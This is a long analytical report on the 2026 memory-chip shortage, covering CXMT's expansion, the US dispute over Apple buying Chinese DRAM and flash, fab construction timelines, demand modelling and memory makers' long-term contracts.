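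The results so far are poor. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, a generation behind HBM3E, with yields of 35% for the dies and 70% for the finished stacks, so only about a quarter of the starting silicon ends up in a working product (0.35 × 0.70). The same wafers would earn a much higher margin if used for conventional memory. A company that cared only about profit would wait to make HBM, but CXMT has state shareholders, and Beijing wants China to be able to build AI systems without foreign chips.

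If Wang and colleagues are right about HBM, it will take about 60,000 of the 152,000 wafers a month that CXMT adds between 2026 and 2028, which lowers the estimate of how much memory the company could add. The other 92,000 would provide only 2–2.6% of the world's memory, and the low-yielding HBM wafers would add a few tenths of a per cent. Slower progress on HBM would therefore leave more wafers for ordinary DRAM.

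### Whether Chinese buyers will absorb the extra memory

Most of CXMT's chips stay in China, at least at first. Sales outside the mainland and Hong Kong made up 3% of its revenue in 2025, according to Yicai. A source told Nikkei that the Hefei and Beijing plants were running at full capacity and that Chinese companies wanted more as soon as possible, Tom's Hardware reported. HP, Asus and Acer have begun putting CXMT memory in some notebooks, but only in limited volumes, because CXMT reserves much of its output for customers such as Huawei, according to a Nikkei report cited by TrendForce.

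However, CXMT's chips can help foreign buyers even if they are sold only in China. If a Chinese phone maker buys from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung can sell that chip to someone else or use the wafer for another product. S&P Global (2026) made this argument in February. The argument holds as long as Chinese companies would otherwise have bought foreign memory, and they still buy a lot of it. According to *Will Samsung INICS Corporation's Monopoly Be Shaken?* (Kim, 2026), Goldman Sachs forecast in August that CXMT could meet 50% of China's DRAM demand within two years. Foreign makers would presumably supply most of the rest.

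Some buyers appear to be switching to CXMT. An AI server company in Shenzhen that used to buy from Micron has greatly increased its purchases from CXMT in 2026, an industry insider told Yicai. Another source said that more than 30% of the Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, contained CXMT memory, and that suppliers expected this to approach 50% soon. CXMT became the largest supplier of LPDDR4X, an older phone memory, after Korean and American makers cut production, according to TrendForce's *CXMT*. Those makers were already leaving the LPDDR4X market, so CXMT did not push them out. But without CXMT, Chinese phone makers would have had to compete for the remaining foreign chips.

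Prices also suggest that China is part of the world market. If CXMT were supplying a separate Chinese market, ample supply should have made memory noticeably cheaper there. Wang and colleagues found that CXMT's average price in the first quarter of 2026 was only 5–10% below those of the three large makers. They expect the gap to widen, mainly because the large makers sell more of the expensive server memory. A merchant in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market told Yicai that CXMT's products cost about as much as Samsung's or even more, and Nikkei's sources also reported near-equal prices for PC makers. The merchant is only one source, but in all three accounts CXMT no longer sells at a large discount. Chinese buyers are apparently short of memory too, and will pay nearly as much for CXMT's products as for those of the large makers.

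CXMT's HBM, unlike its conventional memory, frees hardly any foreign capacity. Foreign makers cannot legally sell advanced HBM to China, so a CXMT stack mostly replaces one that a Chinese company could not have bought or would have had to smuggle in. The 92,000 extra wafers of conventional memory are therefore a better guide than the full 152,000 to how much the expansion could ease the shortage abroad.

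The freed memory may not reach PC buyers either. Samsung can use a wafer it no longer needs for Chinese phones to make server memory for an American cloud company. TrendForce analyst Wang Yuqi told Yicai that servers account for 60–65% of the DRAM market and will reach 70% by 2027. TechRadar's advice to consumers is therefore sound, but less because of where CXMT's chips go than because the added supply is small and cloud companies can outbid PC makers for whatever memory it frees.

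Expansion on this scale did not stop prices from rising in 2026. CXMT was on course to add about 85,000 wafers a month that year, more than any other maker according to Wang and colleagues' figures, yet contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly quadrupled. Prices might have risen further without the expansion. TrendForce expects a smaller price increase in the fourth quarter. It attributes the slowdown to price ceilings in long-term agreements and the limits of what PC and phone makers can pay, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce also expects makers to ship more memory that quarter but does not give that as a reason for the slowdown.

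CXMT could have a larger effect on prices once demand weakens. Its DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals', which would normally make it one of the first to cut production in a slump. But in 2023 CXMT spent about $213 to make every $100 of memory it sold, and its state backers kept funding it. If they do so again, CXMT could keep adding memory to the market while other makers cut production.

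## The American dispute over buying Chinese memory

When Ternus said in October 2026 that every option was open, members of Congress had been objecting to Apple's interest in Chinese memory for three months. The dispute concerns two companies, CXMT and the NAND flash maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). The Pentagon considers both to be linked to the Chinese military. Apple says it would use their chips in devices for China, leaving more memory for other markets. Opponents say any purchase would strengthen Micron's Chinese competitors.

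### What Apple has said and done

Apple had already considered using YMTC flash memory for some iPhones in China in 2022, and senators asked the director of national intelligence to examine the risks, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Akhter writes that Apple suspended the plan after the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

Apple's current interest in Chinese memory became public in late June 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that the company was lobbying the administration for clearance to buy DRAM from CXMT, according to Qi's *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Apple had also negotiated with YMTC, according to *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026), a *Fortune* article on the website of Senator Jim Banks, who opposes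 the purchase.

Much of this rests on unnamed sources. In their July letter to Apple, published by Senator Schumer's office (2026), the senators cited "credible reports" that the company had begun testing CXMT's DRAM. The best confirmation comes from Apple, which told lawmakers that it would use the chips in devices for the Chinese market, according to MacRumors' *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips* (2026). Apple had announced no purchase from either company at the end of July, according to *Chinese Memory Chips Put Apple Under Senate Pressure* (2026), another article on Banks's site. Ternus was still talking about options in October.

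Apple could buy from CXMT without a licence, but Akhter writes that it wanted an assurance that the government would not later cut off the supply with sanctions. The request is understandable after 2022, because a company that designs a phone around a supplier's chips can lose months of work if it can no longer use that supplier.

### What American law allows

Three American measures apply to CXMT, YMTC or both, and none of them forbids Apple to buy their chips.

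The Pentagon's Section 1260H list names companies that it believes have ties to China's military. The list helps government contractors avoid security threats and warns private companies about the risks of dealing with such firms, according to Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. CXMT joined the list in January 2025 and stayed on it after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). Sobolik instead describes the June decision as putting CXMT and YMTC back on the list. The two accounts differ because the Pentagon published a new version without the two companies in February, then quickly withdrew it. The Pentagon never explained why it had left them out, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a July analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies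 (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what companies can send to a listed firm, but not what they can buy from one. YMTC has been on the list since 2022, but CXMT is not on it. According to AppleMagazine, Reuters reported in June that the government had held off adding CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. CXMT does face a separate rule on exports of equipment and other goods for advanced chip factories in China.

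The difference between buying and sending matters because a phone maker often works with its supplier as well as ordering from it. If Apple wanted CXMT memory for iPhones, its engineers would help CXMT meet Apple's requirements for heat and consistency, according to ChinaTalk's May assessment, *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* Similar work with YMTC could involve passing on controlled technology, for which Apple would need a licence. Stanciuc (2026) argues more narrowly, in *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips*, that no rule stops Apple from buying the chips off the shelf.

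The third measure is a federal procurement ban, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023. From December 2027 it will stop government agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from CXMT or YMTC. Suppliers can still use the chips in products for other customers. The detailed regulation for contractors was still pending in August, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese consultancy.

| Measure | CXMT | YMTC | What a private company may still do |
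|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's 1260H list | On the list | On the list | Buy from both |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Not on the list | On the list since 2022 | Buy finished chips from both, but send YMTC controlled goods or technology only with a licence |
| Federal procurement ban, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered | Use the chips in products for customers other than the government |

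### The letters of July 2026

Like Apple, nine trade associations representing electronics companies and other memory buyers asked the government for help. CSIS reported that they wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries about an "urgent imbalance" in the market. They wanted more factories in the United States and allied countries, and asked the government to ensure that consumer-facing companies got a share of existing capacity.

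That second request could work quickly, because moving even a few wafers from HBM to DDR5 would help PC and phone makers. But AI companies would get less memory, and the administration wants them to build faster.

Memory makers do not want officials to allocate their output. On 1 July the trade association SEMI, which represents more than 3,000 companies in the chip supply chain, wrote to four cabinet secretaries. Its letter, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), warned that "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" could prolong the "demand downturn". "Downturn" must be a slip, because the letter is about a surge in demand. SEMI argued that companies were already responding. It expected spending on equipment for memory fabs to rise 29% in 2026, to $52 billion, and another 11% in 2027.

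SEMI did ask for other government help: an extension of the tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026, easier environmental permits, and possibly tax credits for people buying electronics. The consumer credits would help people pay for laptops but wouldn't increase the supply of memory, so while supply is short, much of the money would probably reach memory makers through higher prices. Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung are all SEMI members, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*.

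The three makers also oppose opening the market to Chinese suppliers, according to CSIS, but SEMI's letter does not mention China. SEMI also represents equipment makers, some of which sell to Chinese fabs, so its members may have found it hard to agree on a position.

On 14 July John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and George Whitesides, a Democratic representative from California, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked for tighter restrictions on YMTC and a fast review of whether to add CXMT to the Entity List, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). They also wanted the United States to work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep both companies out of allied supply chains.

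Their letter also proposed a ban on purchases, but only for chips used in AI systems, data centres, federal IT and critical infrastructure. iPhones sold in China do not clearly fall into any of these categories. In its headline, the committee urges Lutnick to "hold firm" on a ban, but no general ban exists, and the one its chairman requested might not stop Apple from buying Chinese memory for those phones.

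Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 22 July that he feared the administration's approach would both raise electronics prices and speed up the adoption of Chinese memory (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Higher prices for Samsung or Micron memory give buyers more reason to try CXMT.

A week later, seven senators went further than the House letter, asking Tim Cook to promise that no Apple product sold anywhere would contain CXMT or YMTC chips. They gave Apple until 21 August to reply. Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, argued that limiting the chips to devices sold in China "cannot be expected to hold", because Apple could extend their use worldwide with a "single procurement decision". He has a point about enforcement, since no law forbids the purchase and the limit would depend on Apple's word unless the government made it a formal condition.

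Some signatories also had local reasons to protect Micron. Both senators from Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, signed the letter, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*. Senator Schumer's office presented the letter as a defence of the memory industry in central New York, where Micron plans a fab. Micron has also lobbied for stricter limits on partnerships with Chinese firms that the government considers security risks, according to a press report quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI*.

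### No decision by December

According to Stanciuc, Lutnick said in August that the administration opposed Apple's buying Chinese memory. This was a statement of policy and did not change the law. On 24 August Micron's shares fell on a rumour that President Trump would let Apple go ahead after a visit by President Xi in September. Evans (2026) cautioned in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* that the story relied heavily on one social media post. Nobody appears to have confirmed it.

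On 28 August, CXMT sued the Pentagon in Washington to get off the 1260H list, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). It argues that its chips follow a common civilian standard and are not defence hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to justify the label. He said recent rulings on other Chinese companies suggest that judges are willing to examine the Pentagon's evidence. A victory would help CXMT's reputation with foreign buyers, but it would not lift the procurement ban, because Congress named CXMT separately in the law that imposes it.

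Seyfferth (2026), in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, reported on 12 November that Senator Tom Cotton wanted to bar CXMT from the American market. A week later, Lauryn Williams, who also wrote the July analysis for CSIS, said in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026) that American companies have to weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have announced a decision on Apple's request or on adding CXMT to the Entity List.

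### Dependence, subsidies and security

The fullest case against buying comes from Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity. Akhter acknowledges that Microsoft would benefit from cheaper memory, which makes the argument for excluding a supplier somewhat more credible. Akhter expects CXMT to create the same kind of dependence that Apple developed on China, whether or not anything is wrong with its chips. Apple spent many years building its Chinese assembly network, investing $55 billion a year by 2015, and Beijing gained influence over the company as a result. In 2018 Apple moved mainland customers' iCloud data and encryption keys to a state-owned operator, and in 2024 it removed Western messaging apps from its Chinese store on the day regulators ordered it to.

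However, standard memory is easier to replace than an assembly network. Kong Tuan Yuen of the National University of Singapore told *Fortune* that most global firms would use CXMT only as a secondary source. But if Beijing stopped CXMT's deliveries during a shortage, Samsung and Micron might have no spare chips to sell Apple. If Apple used CXMT's chips only in China, the loss would mainly affect sales that Beijing can already disrupt in other ways. The danger grows if Apple starts using the chips elsewhere, as Schumer expects.

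The subsidy argument also depends on timing. Moolenaar and Whitesides wrote that every American purchase would "directly subsidize" the Chinese military's development of memory technology. In 2026 CXMT could already sell everything it made at close to world prices, so an order from Apple would bring it little extra money.

If Apple and Dell have approved CXMT's chips before the next slump, however, CXMT could then offer them low prices and take orders that Micron needs. CXMT's state shareholders have covered heavy losses before, while Micron has to satisfy private investors as it carries out about $200 billion of planned spending in the United States. Akhter points to Qimonda and Japan's Elpida, which failed despite government help. Both collapsed before CXMT existed, so their failures are evidence of how dangerous a slump can be for a memory maker, but not much evidence about Chinese subsidies.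 The Commerce Department has also subsidised Micron, awarding it more than $6 billion for fabs in Idaho and New York, according to CSIS.

Apple's approval might be worth more to CXMT than Apple's money. A Citi analyst quoted by Akhter said that Apple's interest alone was "a strong validation of CXMT's product reliability". Apple's engineers could also help CXMT improve its processes, and some of what CXMT learned would carry over to HBM. ChinaTalk acknowledges this risk but considers it small, because large Chinese phone and cloud companies already push CXMT to improve, and export controls hold it back more than a lack of customers does.

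The chips themselves could pose security risks, because DRAM holds passwords, messages and encryption keys while a device is using them. A manufacturer could in theory add a hidden circuit that alters this data or copies it to another part of memory when a certain pattern arrives. The chip has no internet connection, so a spy would also need software on the device to send the data out. Encrypting data before it reaches the memory makes such an attack much harder, and Apple's processors do this for the memory that handles their most sensitive keys.

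Flash carries a different risk because it keeps data when the power is off. A complete solid-state drive also contains a controller with its own software, which an attacker could use to change files or hide malicious code. An iPhone encrypts files before writing them to flash, so a bare YMTC chip would be less dangerous there than a finished drive in an office PC. Poor quality can be a security problem too. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of DRAM so often that bits in neighbouring rows change, and researchers have taken control of computers this way. Chips from the three large makers have also had this weakness. Buyers can test for it, but a well-hidden malicious circuit is much harder to find.

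### Whether Chinese chips would help buyers

Apple argues that each CXMT chip in an iPhone for China would free a Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron chip for a device sold elsewhere. That is true for Apple, whose supply would become more secure, but not for the world as a whole, because CXMT has no spare output. If Apple outbids a Chinese phone maker for a million chips, the phone maker may turn to the same Samsung supply that Apple has just given up. The purchase would add to world supply only if it led CXMT to expand faster, and equipment is a bigger obstacle to that than a lack of orders.

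Consumers would therefore gain only if Apple and others could use CXMT to negotiate better prices. ChinaTalk, which favours allowing the chips in products for China, roughly estimates that access to CXMT could moderate price rises by 5–15%. Even if the whole price of DRAM fell by that much, the saving on the $210 of memory in a typical 16-gigabyte laptop would be about $10–30. The threat to switch suppliers is also weak when the alternative supplier has sold out. Evans noted reports that CXMT and YMTC had hardly lowered their prices for Apple.

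The complaint about market power is stronger. Even Akhter, who wants to keep CXMT out, acknowledges the three large makers' record of price-fixing in the 2000s. ChinaTalk describes supply deals in which makers can change the price after delivering the chips. A buyer with a fourth approved supplier could resist such terms once the shortage eased, but Micron would also be most exposed to subsidised competition then. Most of the benefit to buyers and most of the danger to Micron would therefore come after the shortage, although both sides present the decision as an answer to it.

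ChinaTalk suggests allowing purchases now and blocking them later, which would let Washington protect Micron before the next slump. But temporary permission would bring back the problem Apple had with YMTC. Apple would have to approve CXMT's chips and plan products around them, knowing that the government intended to withdraw the permission.

ChinaTalk also suggests that profitable American orders might tempt CXMT to make less HBM for Chinese AI companies. This argument has weakened since May, because CXMT already earns very high margins on ordinary memory without American customers, yet still plans to expand HBM.

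Adding CXMT to the Entity List, as Moolenaar, Whitesides and Akhter want, could make the shortage worse. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM maker, stopped production within five months of its listing in 2018. A similar collapse at CXMT would remove several times as much memory as the shortfall TrendForce estimated for 2026. But a collapse is unlikely, since YMTC and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC survived being listed, and CXMT is much larger than Jinhua was. A listing that only stopped CXMT from expanding would do much less damage to supply.

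## Whether the shortage will last until 2030

The 2026 warnings repeatedly mention 2030, which Michael Dell gave as a date for new capacity and SK Hynix gave as the end of the shortage. IT之家 presented Dell's forecast as consistent with those of SK Hynix and Micron, although Micron's chief executive has not said what year the shortage will end.

### What the makers have forecast

SK Hynix has made the longest forecast. In July its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, called 2027 the "worst year", as Roach reported, and on 28 October the company repeated the 2030 date with its third-quarter results. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, wrote that SK Hynix expects the shortage to persist "through 2030", which could mean a year longer than the "until 2030" that headlines usually use. Kim Woo-hyun, the finance chief, said the shortage would last because advanced chips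 are getting harder to make and new fabs take years to build, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, a Chinese account of the results call.

SK Hynix also said that it had in effect sold all the DRAM and HBM it could make until 2029, but it was counting volumes still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

Micron's outlook for 2028 worsened over the summer. In June Sanjay Mehrotra expected supply to improve gradually in 2028. On 30 September he predicted "greater tightness in the industry in 2027 and in 2028 versus 2026" and said that Micron did "not have line of sight" to a return to balance, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). The two forecasts can both be right, since supply may improve while demand grows faster.

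Samsung looks less far ahead. In July Jaejune Kim, who runs its memory sales, said that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and that the shortage might last until 2028, according to 董's *三星电话会* (2026). According to 권's *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (2026), the company said on 29 October that supply would stay tight in 2028, but it based this on the views of market research firms. The later forecast adds little independent evidence, because such firms get much of their information from memory makers.

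All three makers therefore expect a shortage in 2027 and 2028, but only SK Hynix extends it to 2030.

### How a fab goes from bare land to working chips

A chipmaker first needs a site with permits, water and a very large supply of electricity. This stage can take as long as the construction. Micron announced its New York project in October 2022. In September 2025, it told investors that it had completed only the initial phases of the environmental study. It broke ground in January 2026 and expects the first wafers in 2030. A chipmaker can save much of this time by building beside an existing plant.

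The building usually takes one to two years to construct. It needs massive foundations, because a vibration too small for a person to feel can blur a circuit pattern. Contractors then fit out the clean room with air filters, ultrapure water and pipes for dozens of gases and chemicals, which takes roughly another six months to a year. In its summary of Micron's June results call, Moomoo lists permits, construction times and a lack of skilled workers among the things slowing the industry's expansion.

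Next the maker moves in hundreds of machines, many of which it had to order at least a year ahead. Engineers connect and calibrate them, then start the first wafers. Many early dies fail, so the engineers trace the faults and adjust the process. Customers also test the chips before placing large orders. Micron said on a call in September that a new fab usually takes several quarters after its first output to add much supply, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the call.

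Estimates of how long a new fab takes vary with the start and end points used. Samsung says a new fab takes more than three years to begin production, while Dell says four. Micron held a groundbreaking ceremony for its first new Idaho fab in September 2022 and expects wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years later, though that period included the 2023 slump.

A fab that a maker starts building in December 2026 will therefore add little memory before 2030. Samsung said in October that even the extra money it expects the industry to invest in 2027 will hardly raise output in 2028. This is the best-supported part of the makers' case. Supply until about 2029 depends on buildings that already stand or are under construction, because makers can add few others in time.

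### Quicker ways to make more memory

Makers can raise output sooner by installing machines in space they already have. SK Hynix has been equipping M15X, a fab in Cheongju, South Korea, and expects it to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Micron saved time by taking over an existing fab in Tongluo, Taiwan. Dolphin Research reported in its summary of the June call that the site would ship in volume by mid-2027, about one quarter ahead of plan, and that Micron was building a second clean room there.

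Denser chips are another quick way to increase supply. SK Hynix is moving more production to its newest process, called 1c, which fits more bits on each wafer, and Micron plans to start volume production on its next process in the second half of 2027. These changes need no new buildings, but they need new machines, and a production line makes less while engineers convert it. SK Hynix also told investors that finer processes were becoming less useful for raising bit output.

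Even so, these sources are adding a lot of memory at the end of 2026. SK Hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM bits in the fourth quarter than in the third. Samsung forecast growth of 15–20%, according to *三星电子财报会实录* (黄, 2026), a Chinese transcript of its October call. Either figure is close to the whole industry's normal growth over a full year.

The fourth-quarter jump will also raise annual growth in 2027. If SK Hynix shipped 100 units in each of the first two quarters of 2026, 10% more in the third and then 25% more in the fourth, it would end the year at 137.5 units a quarter. If it stayed at that level throughout 2027, its shipments for the year would be 23% higher than in 2026. The same calculation gives about 14% for Samsung, whose shipments grew by only a few per cent in the third quarter. Part of the fourth-quarter increase may reflect the timing of HBM4 deliveries, but both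 companies will enter 2027 with much of that year's growth already in place, before any new fab opens.

### The new fabs and when they will matter

The table lists the main DRAM fabs that the three makers are building or filling. The fourth column gives an estimate of when each fab will add substantial supply, allowing up to a year after first output. The exception is M15X, for which SK Hynix has given a date for full capacity.

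| Fab | Place | First output | Substantial output | Change of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X | Cheongju, South Korea | Already producing | Full capacity by end of 2026 | None known |
| Micron Tongluo | Taiwan | Volume shipments by mid-2027 | Second half of 2027 | About a quarter earlier |
| Micron Idaho 1 | Boise, United States | Mid-2027 | First half of 2028 | Earlier: the plan was second half of 2027 |
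| SK Hynix Yongin 1 | Yongin, South Korea | 2027 | 2028 | Earlier: in early 2026 SK Hynix moved the opening from May to February 2027 |
| Samsung P5 | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 | 2029 | Work resumed in November 2025 after a pause |
| Micron Idaho 2 | Boise, United States | End of 2028 | Second half of 2029 | None since June 2026 |
| Micron Hiroshima extension | Japan | End of 2028 | 2029, mainly for newer processes | None known |
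| SK Hynix M17 | Cheongju, South Korea | No date given in October | 2029 or later | Earlier start on the building's shell |
| Micron New York 1 | Clay, United States | 2030 | 2031 | None since June 2026 |

Micron's dates come from its September call, except the earlier date for Idaho 1, which MarketBeat (2025) reported in December 2025. Samsung gave the date for P5 when it restarted the project.

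The Tongluo, Idaho 1 and Yongin 1 fabs start in 2027 and should noticeably increase supply in 2028. P5, Idaho 2 and the Hiroshima extension start in 2028 and should do the same in 2029. When makers have changed their plans, they have generally sped them up. Dell's date of 2029 or 2030 fits the later group but not the earlier one, so buyers should see some extra supply at least a year before he suggested.

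Extra supply in 2028 may not ease the shortage, however. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in 2027 and again in 2028, which is no faster than in 2026. On Micron's figures, then, the new fabs will only keep shipments growing as older sources of growth run down. Samsung partly blames HBM. It told investors that the dies in HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, will be larger and need more layers of metal wiring, so HBM's trade ratio against ordinary DRAM will keep rising. SK Hynix similarly told analysts who asked about a glut that more investment and more fabs do not necessarily mean more supply.

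### How fast demand would have to grow

If supply until 2029 is largely fixed, the 2030 forecast depends mainly on demand. SK Hynix cited market researchers who expect cloud companies' capital spending to rise by more than 60% in 2027 and spending on AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by about 40% a year until 2030. The company expects sales of PCs and phones to fall.

A simple model shows what those numbers would mean for memory. It starts in 2026 with supply 2% below demand, the upper end of TrendForce's July estimate. Servers make up 62% of demand, within TrendForce's range of 60–65%, and demand from everything else stays flat. Supply grows by 24% a year until 2030, the rate Micron expects for 2027 and 2028. The table gives the surplus (+) or shortage (−) as a percentage of demand.

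| Yearly growth in servers' demand for memory | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +2.5% | +5.5% | +7.3% | +7.7% |
| 35% | −0.1% | −0.2% | −1.9% | −5.0% |
| 40% | −2.6% | −5.5% | −10.2% | −16.1% |

SK Hynix is right that the shortage will get worse every year if server memory grows by 40% a year, but at 30% the shortage ends in 2027. TrendForce's record on 2026 prices and laptop shipments suggests that no forecaster can predict this growth four years ahead to within ten percentage points. In practice, prices would change long before a shortage reached 16%, and some customers would give up on buying.

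The 40% in SK Hynix's forecast also refers to spending. Some of that money will go on higher prices, buildings and power equipment, so the number of memory bits could grow more slowly. Micron expects server shipments to rise by a high-teens percentage in both 2026 and 2027. If they rise by 18%, memory per server would have to grow by 19% a year for servers' total memory demand to grow by 40%, or by 10% for it to grow by 30%. Micron said in September that memory per server was growing slightly more slowly than it had expected, while supply was short. Customers might want much more memory than they are getting, but nobody can measure that directly.

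The result is just as sensitive to supply. If makers shipped 30% more DRAM in 2027 instead of 24%, the 40% row would begin with a 2% surplus. The large shipments that Samsung and SK Hynix planned for the end of 2026 make that more plausible than the annual forecasts imply.

Micron and SK Hynix both expect self-driving cars and robots to add to demand later in the decade. Micron says that a fully self-driving car typically needs more than 200 gigabytes of memory. But a million such cars a year would use only about 0.4% of the DRAM sold worldwide in a year at the third-quarter 2026 rate, so sales would have to reach tens of millions a year to affect the shortage much.

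### Profits, caution and long contracts

The companies making these forecasts are earning record profits. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter to early September, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, about 99% of the company's operating profit, according to 권's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026).

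The belief that the shortage will last helps sustain those margins. By the autumn, the makers had less to gain from frightening buyers about HBM in 2027, because Samsung and SK Hynix had finished their negotiations for that year and Micron had signed agreements for most of its supply. But Micron said that most of its talks with customers were now about 2028, the year for which its forecast had worsened.

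The makers also want to reassure shareholders. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's shares rose by 10.9% on the day it repeated the 2030 forecast but were still just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Its managers said on the call that the shares were undervalued. Samsung's shares fell after its record results because investors doubted that the technology boom would last, according to *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (The Irish Times, 2026). These falls suggest that many investors do not expect such profits to last until 2030, although a share price is not a forecast of memory supply.

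The makers are investing much more than before, but two of them also plan to return large sums to shareholders. Samsung planned to spend 84.4 trillion won in 2026, 60% more than in 2025, and plans to return 90–110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in capacity and to return about 100 trillion won, partly from one-off gains on its stake in the flash maker Kioxia. Micron, which in December 2025 had planned to spend about $20 billion in its whole 2026 fiscal year, expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half. Makers that fully trusted their own forecasts might be expected to put nearly all their cash into new fabs. The payouts show that a lack of money is not limiting supply, but they do not prove that the makers are holding it back, because time limits how much a maker can usefully spend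 on a fab in any one year.

SK Hynix plans to avoid another glut by building the shells of its new fabs early, opening the clean rooms in stages and installing machines only as demand requires. Machines account for most of a fab's cost, so the company can delay most of the spending until it is surer of its customers. The plan could also shorten a later shortage, because a maker with an empty building ready needs perhaps a year and a half to produce chips instead of four years. By 2029 SK Hynix should be able to respond to demand much faster than it could in 2025. Micron is also putting most of its extra spending into buildings.

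Long-term supply agreements have made this investment less risky. All three makers now sign contracts that usually run for five years.

| Maker | Agreements by autumn 2026 | What they cover | Protection for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 14 customers | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Agreed price range, deposits |
| Micron | 26 agreements | More than 35% of expected revenue until 2030 | Payment due even if the customer takes no chips; mostly minimum and maximum prices |
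| Samsung | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | Target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 | Binding volumes, large prepayments |

Three quarters of the revenue Micron expects from its agreements comes with set pricing terms, and the rest depends on regular negotiation at market prices. Suppose a contract sets a minimum of $8 per gigabyte and a maximum of $14. The customer pays $14 if the market price is $20, and $8 if it falls to $5. These limits protect the buyer from price spikes and let the maker plan a fab knowing roughly what part of its output will earn.

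These contracts are better evidence than speeches because customers have committed money to them. Micron has about $150 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and customers have made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. But the contracts show only that customers want a guaranteed supply of memory until 2030 or 2031. A cloud company that worries more about a shortage than about an unnecessary expense would sign even if it thought a shortage in 2029 was fairly unlikely.

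### The case for an earlier end

Several analysts expect the shortage to ease well before SK Hynix expects it to. TrendForce forecasts falling contract prices in 2028. Sigmaintell thinks the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027, and Barclays lowered its rating on Dell's shares partly because it expected memory prices to return to normal. These forecasts could come true without AI failing, because the market would ease even if server demand grew by about 30% a year.

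Some of the present demand may not be real. SK Hynix said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. In a shortage, a buyer that needs 100 stacks and expects to receive half its order has a reason to ask for 200. If enough buyers did so, orders could reach twice the supply even in a nearly balanced market, and the extra orders would disappear as soon as deliveries improved. SK Hynix says its negotiations are based on customers' specific purchasing plans, and Dell said in September that it saw no sign of double ordering among its own customers. Deposits and compulsory payments make false orders expensive, so signed contracts are a fairly reliable measure of demand, and much more reliable than the requests beyond them.

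A fall in AI spending would do more damage. Ganglani reported that investors feared a slowdown because of delays in building data centres and doubts about whether AI would earn enough. The Bank of Korea estimated in late October that if the big American technology companies cut their spending, South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than it had forecast, a difference close to a tenth of the country's yearly exports. This was a scenario and not the bank's main prediction.

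SK Hynix answers that AI investment no longer depends on a few companies. Ordinary businesses and governments are now investing too, so when one investor cuts back, others buy more, according to 이데일리's *AI수요 충분히 견조…2030년까지 메모리 공급 부족* (2026). This argument works for a problem at one company, such as a delayed data centre, but is weaker if AI services disappoint in general, since cloud companies, start-ups and their lenders would all become more cautious at the same time. For now, orders support SK Hynix's argument, with Dell's backlog of AI servers growing by nearly 40% during its third fiscal quarter.

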